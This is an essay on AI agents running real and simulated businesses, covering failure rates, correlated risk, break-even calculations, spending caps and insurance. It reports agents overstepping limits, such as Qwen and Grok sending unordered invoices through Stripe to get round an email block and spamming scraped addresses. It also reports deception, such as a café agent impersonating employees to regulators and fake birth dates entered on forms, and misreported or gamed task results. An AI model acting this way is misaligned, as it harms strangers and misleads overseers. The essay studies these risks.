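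This matters less to someone who wants to know what happens when Claude starts any business it likes, because choosing the idea is part of the job. The owner of an existing print shop would learn much more from several runs of a print shop. The 15 results also aren't fully independent. The businesses all traded during the same few days of the holiday season, and every sale came through Google Ads, so a problem there could have hurt them all.

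None of the 15 businesses went bankrupt, but this is weak evidence of safety. If all 15 had the same probability of going bankrupt in the first 77 hours, the 95 percent upper limit on that probability would be 18 percent, and the result doesn't cover anything later. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.5's two bankruptcies came on day 17, so a trial this short would have missed them.

### Harm that profit does not record

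In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. Each model had one run of up to 72 hours. They had no revenue, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself, and together finished with $1,740 of the original $2,100. Judged only by money, this looks like a mild failure, with an average loss of about $51 per model.

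But one of the agents, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, had sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work that nobody had ordered. It had set up a service that audits public software projects, and it emailed free reports to their owners until its email providers blocked it for sending too much. To get around the block, it sent the invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails them to customers directly.

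xAI's Grok 4.5 did something similar on a smaller scale, with $81 in invoices. It had also collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from a public forum and advertised a résumé service to them. One of them complained of getting about three emails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and canceled the invoices.

If a stranger had paid one of those invoices by mistake, the agent's profit would have gone up. A score based only on profit can therefore fail to reflect this kind of harm, or even rise because of it.

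The final balances also left out the cost of running the models. Bottleneck Labs spent about $2,800 running them, nearly eight times what the agents spent on their businesses. The losses in MMM-Bench exclude computing costs too.

An earlier trial, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, put GPT-5.6 Sol in charge of an existing iPhone app for 24 hours. After failing to place advertisements, the agent paid $99.50 for a campaign of 50 testers to increase the number of users, and offered them an incentive to buy the app. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the seven models in the later trial, where it offered to repair web pages. These two runs do not fairly measure how much its results vary from run to run, because the business, budget, instructions and length all changed.

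Andon Labs also has two physical businesses with AI managers, and each is a single run. One is Andon Market, a San Francisco store with a manager based on Claude. The store's balance fell from $100,000 to $60,000 in five months, according to an SFGate report that Slashdot quotes.

The other is a café in Stockholm with a manager based on Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by May 2026, about a month after opening, the café had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and made $5,700 in sales. Andon Labs hoped that this mostly reflected setup costs, but the café was still not making a profit in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that on many days the AI model alone cost at least as much as the café took in.

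PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes how the café's manager also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators during its first two weeks. That might do a business no harm at first but lead to the loss of a permit later. In MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude refused to enter a false one. An owner would want to know about this difference, but it has no effect on the ranking by profit.

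### Why simulations may understate the worst outcomes

In most simulations, an agent can't lose much more than its starting money. A real company can also owe rent, wages, refunds and damages. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, so it might still owe rent if it closed the store after five months. A limited company protects its owner from many such debts, but then the landlord or the suppliers bear the loss.

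Suppose a business starts with $500 and has a 10 percent chance of losing it all. The expected loss is $50. If each bankruptcy also leaves $20,000 in unpaid claims, the total expected loss is $2,050. The bankruptcy rate is the same in both cases, so a simulation that leaves out unpaid claims could estimate the rate correctly and still omit most of the loss.

Simulated businesses don't get sued or fined. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee proposed a contract that fixed the price of onions months in advance. The agent and a second agent acting as its CEO were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The agent also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Both would count as ordinary business in a simulator that tracks only sales and bills.

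Physical harm is even harder to include in a simulation. An academic at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asked who would be to blame if a customer of the AI-run café got food poisoning, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026).

A simulator can produce only the kinds of trouble its designers thought of. Andon Labs based several of the difficulties in Vending-Bench 2, including dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds, on what it had learned from real vending machines. More runs of the original version would have given a more precise bankruptcy rate, but would not have shown that these difficulties were missing.

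### Why they may also make failure look too common

A simulated agent usually has no one to ask for help. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent is told that the company will provide no further help. In the real trials, people often stepped in. They stopped the onion contract, canceled the invoices, and took back control when the shopkeeping agent mistook a vote on the CEO agent's name for an election and announced that an employee was now the CEO.

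Andon Labs limits the damage in its own businesses too. At Andon Market, it employs the workers itself and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when the AI manager recommended firing someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the decision and carried it out.

A simulated bankruptcy rate may therefore be higher than the real rate for businesses with attentive staff. For the same reason, the lack of a disaster at Andon Market doesn't show that the agent could safely run the store alone.

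Many simulations also keep an agent going when a sensible owner would stop. After Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared its vending business closed with $476 left, the simulation kept charging the daily fee and prompting the model to continue. The owner of a real machine might have been able to sell the stock, end the lease and keep the rest of the money.

Idle time matters less in some real trials than in simulation. Almost every agent in the seven-model trial spent most of its time asleep, including one that slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Sleeping earned nothing but cost very little. In Vending-Bench 2, the fee eventually bankrupts an agent that waits long enough. A real shop that pays rent is more like the simulation in this respect.

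Simulated suppliers may also be worse than real ones. E-Commerce Bench includes many frauds, which makes it a useful test of whether an agent can spot them, but a real owner could give the agent a list of wholesalers the business already trusts. A language model playing a supplier may also agree to something no real wholesaler would, which could make the simulation too easy or too hard. We can't tell which from the first phase of Project Vend, because Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler there.

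### Has anyone compared the two directly?

A direct test would run the same agent several times in a real business and in a simulation of that business, then compare the results. The published accounts of these trials contain no such comparison, though someone may have made one elsewhere.

GPT-5.6 Sol averaged $9,619 in Vending-Bench 2 but earned no revenue in either of its real trials with Bottleneck Labs. This is only a rough comparison, because the model ran a simulated vending machine for a year in the first case and had a day to find customers for an app in the second. Even in simulation, its results differ widely from one business to another.

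Andon Labs is well placed to test this because it has vending machines in the offices of OpenAI and xAI and has run its simulation hundreds of times, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. Comparing final profits would still take many real shops. An easier first step would be to compare how often the agent makes particular mistakes in simulation and in real shops, such as ordering the same goods twice or selling below cost. Even one shop would provide some data, since it places many orders.

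The mistakes look similar in simulation and in real businesses. The café's manager ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited memory, saying it forgot old orders once they dropped out of its recent history. In the original Vending-Bench, however, Backlund and Petersson found little connection between the day an agent's memory filled up and the day it stopped making sales. Similar mistakes may therefore have different causes in the two settings, and a fix that works in one might not work in the other.

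For now, simulations are more useful for finding out what can go wrong than for estimating how often it will. An owner who saw an agent sell below cost in simulation would have good reason to check for it in a real shop. The owner would have much less reason to assume that a simulated bankruptcy rate of 10 percent applies to that shop.

### When copies fail together

A company might use the same agent in ten shops. If each shop has a 10 percent chance of bankruptcy in a year, one will go bankrupt on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten is one in ten billion. But if every bankruptcy comes from a shared cause that hits all the shops at once, that chance is 10 percent.

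For n shops that each have a probability p of bankruptcy, the standard deviation of the number of bankruptcies is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

Here ρ is the correlation between any two shops. For the ten shops, the standard deviation is 0.95 when ρ is 0, 1.6 when ρ is 0.2 and 3 when ρ is 1. The average is one bankruptcy in all three cases.

Failures among copies of one model are likely to be somewhat correlated because the copies share the same weaknesses. If a customer found a message that persuaded one copy to give away its stock, other customers could send the same message to every shop the model runs. An update to the model could also change all the copies on the same day. After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic warned that agents based on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons.

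Separate simulated runs don't show the risk that many shops run by the same agent will fail together. Suppose that one agent always goes bankrupt on 10 percent of seeds and never on the others, while a second agent has a 10 percent chance of going bankrupt on every seed. In a test with one run on each of 100 seeds, each agent would go bankrupt about ten times. But if each agent ran ten shops in the same world, the first would lose all of them or none, while the second would usually lose none, one or two.

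Researchers could tell these agents apart by running several copies on each of many seeds and checking whether the bankruptcies cluster by seed. The correlation ρ is then the intraclass correlation from earlier, with seeds as the groups. But this test would miss a shared cause the simulator doesn't include, such as a persuasive message that spreads online.

Using a second copy of a model to check the first has the same problem. In the second phase of Project Vend, the CEO agent was supposed to impose discipline on the shopkeeper, and discounts fell by about 80 percent. But the CEO agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots.

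A checker from another company might have different blind spots, but this isn't guaranteed. Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet both turned to Stripe invoices when they reached their email limits. Their identical tools and instructions may explain the similarity, and two cases are too few to show how often different models fail in the same way.

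## When should the chance of one bad run stop an agent from being deployed?

An agent that sometimes ruins a business can still be worth using if ruin is rare enough and the owner can absorb the loss. The acceptable rate of ruin depends on what a good run earns, what a bad run costs and what the owner would do without the agent. An owner with only one business may need a much lower rate than the rate at which the agent pays off on average.

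### The break-even rate

Suppose that an agent gains $10,000 in a good run and loses $50,000 in a bad one. Without the agent, the owner could earn a sure $3,000, perhaps by renting out the shop. If p is the chance of a bad run, the agent's average result is

10,000 × (1 − p) − 50,000 × p = 10,000 − 60,000p

This is more than $3,000 only if p is below 7,000 / 60,000, or about 11.7 percent. For any gain G, loss L and sure alternative S,

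break-even rate = (G − S) / (G + L)

An agent can beat the alternative in most runs and still be a poor choice. For example, an agent that has bad runs 15 percent of the time might beat the alternative in the other 85 percent but average only $1,000 per run.

By the formula given earlier, an evaluator needs 25 clean runs to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of bad runs is below 11.7 percent. After five clean runs, the rate could still be as high as 45 percent, and at that rate the agent would lose $17,000 on average.

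An owner who cares only about the average result can decide sooner. The average is linear in p, so the owner needs only a best estimate of p. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after n clean runs is 1 / (n + 2), which falls below 11.7 percent after seven runs. The other 18 runs protect against being wrong, which matters more to some owners than to others.

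### When the loss would end the firm

The calculation so far counts only the $50,000 loss. If that loss would close the firm, the owner also loses all its later profits. Suppose those are worth $200,000 today. A bad run then costs $250,000, which lowers the break-even rate to 2.7 percent, and it takes 110 clean runs to show that the agent's rate of bad runs is below that.

Even a loss that the firm survives can hurt more than its size in dollars suggests. Economists often model this by valuing wealth by its logarithm, so that every doubling of the owner's money counts the same. An owner with wealth W who thinks this way should accept the agent only if p is below

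ln((W + G) / (W + S)) / ln((W + G) / (W − L))

This is the same as choosing the option with the higher geometric mean of final wealth.

| Owner's wealth | Highest acceptable rate of bad runs | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 11.4% | 25 |
| $100,000 | 8.3% | 35 |
| $60,000 | 5.4% | 54 |
| $50,000 | 0% | no number is enough |

The millionaire can almost ignore risk. The last row is too strict for real life, since people accept tiny chances of disaster every day and bankruptcy law usually leaves them with something. But most other models of risk aversion also give a stricter limit when the loss is a larger share of the owner's wealth.

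The alternative usually carries risk too. If a human manager earned $3,000 in most years but closed the $200,000 firm in 2 percent of years, the acceptable failure rate for the agent would rise from 2.7 to 4.6 percent. An owner who rejects any agent that could fail is applying a standard that the human manager doesn't meet.

### One shop or twenty

At a ruin rate of 5 percent, the chance that at least one of 20 independent copies of the agent is ruined is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. But the 20 shops together earn $140,000 on average, compared with $60,000 from the sure alternative. The operator earns less than the alternative only if three or more shops are ruined, and the probability of that is 7.5 percent. With 100 shops, the probability of earning less than the alternative drops to 0.4 percent.

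An operator with many small, independent shops can therefore reasonably decide based on the mean outcome. An operator of 20 shops who turned the agent down would give up $80,000 on average to avoid losses that the other shops' profits would usually cover. An owner with one shop has no other profits to draw on and can reasonably refuse the same agent. Refusing is also reasonable for a company that would be handing over its largest division, or for any job where money can't repair the harm.

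The operator's case depends heavily on the failures being independent. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, show how much a shared fault, such as a bad model update, changes the picture. If the fault strikes with probability q, then as the number of copies grows, the variance of the average result per copy falls only to

q × (1 − q) × (m₀ − m₁)²

Here m₀ is the average result without the fault and m₁ is the average with it. Suppose a shared fault ruins every shop in 1 percent of years, and separate failures bring the total ruin rate to 5 percent. The standard deviation of profit is about $13,100 for a single shop, and the standard deviation of the average profit per shop stays above about $5,700 however many shops there are. In a year when the fault occurs, the operator of 20 shops loses $1 million.

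The operator also has to count losses that fall on other people. Suppose each shop is a separate limited company, and the operator bears only $10,000 of each $50,000 loss, while suppliers and landlords bear the rest. The operator's own break-even rate is then 35 percent. At rates between 11.7 and 35 percent, the agent earns the operator more on average than the sure alternative, but does worse than that alternative once everyone's losses are included.

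### Work that can be tried again

A programmer with good tests can throw away a bad attempt before it does any harm, so a wide spread in scores becomes an advantage. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three attempts averages 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. For an agent that averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, the best of three averages about 74.2. For one that averages 68 with a standard deviation of 10, it averages about 76.5. The second agent is therefore the better choice for this programmer, though the first is better for a job that will be done only once.

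This works only if the tests can identify a good attempt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes 1,750 attempts by four models. One model submitted work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44 percent of cases. Picking the attempt with the highest score can also reward cheating, as it would have in Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment.

An agent running a business gets no such second attempt, but it could repeat its thinking before it commits money, for example by drafting an order many times and sending the most common version.

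Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, measured how much results varied between runs of the Beer Game, a business-school exercise. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next one up the chain, and pay for excess stock and late deliveries. A language model played every role for 25 simulated weeks, and each setup had 30 runs with identical customer demand. With GPT-5 mini, the average total cost was 3,927 and the worst run cost 8,644.

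Taking a majority vote over 10 or even 100 drafts of each order didn't make the runs more alike, and extreme orders remained. Long and colleagues conclude that the model has a poor ordering policy, which more samples only reproduce. That explains why the orders are bad better than it explains why they still differ between runs. They may differ because two order sizes are sometimes nearly tied, so either can win the vote, and the resulting difference in stock affects every later order.

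### Spending caps

A hard limit on spending worked better in the same game. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked orders that exceeded it. Average costs fell by 25 percent for GPT-5 mini, 41 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and 3 percent for Qwen-3 4B, which had done well without a limit. Llama's spread fell from 46 to 37 percent of its average cost, and because that average also fell, its absolute spread shrank by more than half.

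In the Beer Game, the cap reduced both the average cost and the risk. But panic buying is a major source of losses in that game, and players can't grow the market by spending more, so capping them sacrifices little profit. A startup that needs to advertise could lose much more under a cap.

Results from a synthetic trading market give some idea of how much stricter risk limits might reduce returns. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) compared different limits on position size. A strict 20 percent limit gave the smallest drawdown, but its return was 0.243, just over half the 0.459 earned under a loose 50 percent limit.

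Giving up that much can still make sense for an owner with little money. Suppose a cap halves both outcomes in the worked example, to a $5,000 gain and a $25,000 loss. The break-even rate based on the average outcome falls from 11.7 to 6.7 percent, because a good run now beats the sure $3,000 by only $2,000 instead of $7,000. But the owner with $50,000, who couldn't accept any risk of the full loss, can now accept a rate of up to 4.7 percent.

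A cap on each decision may not be enough if the agent can keep making decisions. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) gave six small models from 2024 and 2025 a simulated slot machine that returned an average of 90 cents per dollar bet. Each game started with $100, and the model could stop at any time. The researchers then varied how much freedom one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, had over its bets.

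| Rule for the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The software sets $70 every round | 2% |
| The model picks up to $70 once and keeps it | 5% |
| The model picks up to $70 every round | 85% |
| The model picks up to its whole balance every round | 80% |

Removing the $70 cap had little effect on how often the model went bankrupt, but it went bankrupt much more often when it could change its bet after a loss. Part of that increase may come from the setup, since a player who starts with $100 and loses a $70 bet can't afford to repeat it, and the model usually stopped there. But three other models also went bankrupt more often when they could choose any bet up to a cap than when they had to bet the full cap every time. The gap remained when both groups had wagered the same total.

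Other agents have behaved better after losses. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) found that its trading agents neither took bigger risks nor traded more often after losing. They also stayed within a limit of five open positions in 23 of 24 runs. Because agents differ, an owner should test how a particular agent behaves after losses, and might cap total monthly spending as well as each order.

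### Stop-loss rules

A stop-loss rule ends an investment once it has lost a set amount. In the same trading study, 97.5 percent of losses stayed within the limits the agents declared in advance. Only 1.5 percent of losing trades lost more than 1.5 times the planned amount.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how useful such a rule is. The paper covers 6,400 closed positions from cryptocurrency-trading agents, mostly in practice accounts that used live prices. Only 205 positions (3.2 percent) ended in liquidation, a forced sale after losses had used up most of the money backing the position. But those positions accounted for 74 percent of the total losses.

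Barton and colleagues calculated that selling automatically after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain would improve the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position. About 60 percent of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. But none of the 16 exit rules they tested made the agents profitable, so an agent can still lose money slowly after a stop-loss removes most of its extreme losses.

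Telling the model about the danger didn't work as a substitute for the automatic rule. When agents were required to state how far the price could move before liquidation, they did so in only 45 percent of cases, and their positions stayed the same size. The automatic rule also failed once, when a software quota left 24 of 35 new positions unprotected over 48 hours.

These results favor limits that the harness enforces. The system in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) checks every order against fixed limits outside the prompt, and stops opening new positions when the account has fallen too far from its peak. Such limits seem unusual in research systems. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviewed a group of academic trading agents and found that none enforced either hard position limits or forced sales.

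A stop-loss would close a shop when its cash falls to a set level. It would also close some shops that would have recovered. Suppose that 8 percent of runs in the worked example end badly, so that the agent averages $5,200. A stop-loss limits the loss in any run to $20,000 but raises the share of losing runs to 12 percent. The average is now $6,400. It would stay above $5,200 as long as fewer than 16 percent of runs lost money.

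A startup is harder to protect with a stop-loss, because it may have to lose money for months before it earns any. In Cheng and colleagues' vending simulation, three of Doubao's five runs recovered from early losses, and a tight stop-loss might have ended those runs before they recovered.

### Approvals and reserves

In the worked example, each percentage point in the ruin rate costs an average of $600 per run. If having a person approve large orders cuts the ruin rate from 10 to 5 percent, the approvals are worth up to $3,000 per run.

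Real trials don't show whether approvals achieve that much. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave the shopkeeping agent no means of paying, so that a person had to check every purchase. Profits improved, but Anthropic also made many other changes. One was to add an AI "CEO", which was a poor substitute for a human check.

Reviewing everything would use up much of the time that the agent saves. Xu and colleagues propose a review only when the loss it should prevent is larger than its cost. On 1,000 recorded attempts at coding tasks, they estimated that this would cut expected shortfall over the worst 5 percent by 72 percent. The true benefit could be much smaller, because the dollar losses were hypothetical and they calculated them largely from the same risk score that triggered the reviews. In a separate test, that score ranked a riskier attempt above a safer one only 64 percent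 of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

A cash reserve gives a business time to recover from mistakes but slows its growth. Some of this protection could come with almost no loss of growth. In E-Commerce Bench, for example, software could move money from the online wallet to the bank account whenever the account ran short. Fan and colleagues caution that their count of avoidable shortages ignores the timing of the platform's payments, so these transfers wouldn't always have rescued the company.

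### Fixed rules instead of judgment

The most drastic way to limit an agent is to replace the model with a simple program. One such program, which beat every model in CEO-Bench, keeps prices fixed, concentrates advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusts server capacity to recent use.

But Chen and colleagues chose its settings based on how well those settings performed, so it may not succeed in a market where nobody has searched for good settings in advance. CEO Arena offers a fairer test, because Yan and colleagues chose the rules for their program, Rule CEO, in a separate search over 75 simulated worlds. Each participant in the main experiment had 24 results.

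| Participant | Average profit or loss | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $116,940 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,440 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,040 | 0% |
| Rule CEO | −$47,300 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$114,500 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$119,790 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,330 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,360 | 12.5% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$434,880 | 37.5% |

Rule CEO did better than five of the eight models, and neither it nor the three models that beat it ever went bankrupt. Replacing GPT-6 Astra with Rule CEO's fixed rules would therefore have cost about $164,000 per company with no measured gain in safety. Replacing Doubao with them would have been an easy decision. Even 24 results without a bankruptcy are one short of the 25 in the worked example, and they came from only three seeds, with several companies sharing each market.

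Rules also need to respond to the market. Yan and colleagues tried a program that never changed its company's opening settings, and it did roughly $100,000 to $145,000 worse than Rule CEO in the same positions. Rule CEO itself lost money on average, so an owner with the choice would have done better to keep the cash.

A program without a language model costs almost nothing to test. Its owner could simulate 10,000 years and measure a 5 percent ruin rate to within about half a percentage point. Doing the same for a model that costs over $100 per run would cost more than $1 million.

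The harness can change an agent's results too. Chen and colleagues moved Claude Fable 5 from their own simple harness to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol to OpenAI's, Codex. Both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and finished with less money. Chen and colleagues suspect that instructions written for software engineering were the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol's results varied so much under a single harness that the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, an owner who changes the harness after 25 clean runs can't assume that those runs still count.

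### What insurers ask for

Insurance could let a small owner accept a risk that otherwise only a large operator could bear. Claims records for AI agents are scarce and go out of date quickly, so *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that insurers base prices on tests instead. They would simulate normal working conditions to estimate how often an agent fails, and use red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break it, to find out how bad a failure could get.

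They also want insurers to ask how much the agent can do without a person and how often people override it. They recommend regular retesting, and some standards already require quarterly technical tests. Their main recommendations don't specify a number of runs, but the worked example shows why specifying one would matter.

Suppose an insurer covers the full $50,000, bases the premium on the highest ruin rate consistent with the tests, and keeps 20 percent of the premium. After 25 clean runs, that rate is 11.3 percent and the premium is about $7,100. If the true ruin rate is 5 percent, the insured agent earns about $2,400 on average, less than the sure $3,000. After 59 clean runs, the premium falls to about $3,100 and average earnings rise to about $6,400. The owner with only $50,000 can now use the agent, because the worst result is a loss of $3,100.

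Claude Fable 5's best CEO-Bench run cost $265. At that price, the 34 extra runs would cost about $9,000, which an operator with three insured copies would recover within a year.

Real premiums would probably include an extra charge for tail risk. Xu and colleagues set the premium by adding a multiple of expected shortfall to the average loss. They argue that an insurer can price only an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because other agents have no comparable history.

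Insurance may also exclude the failures a large operator most needs to cover. Trout and colleagues say that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, and they advise insurers to exclude losses from faults in those models for now. An operator with 20 copies could then insure against separate failures, which the other shops' profits would usually cover anyway, but not against a model fault that ruins all 20 at once.
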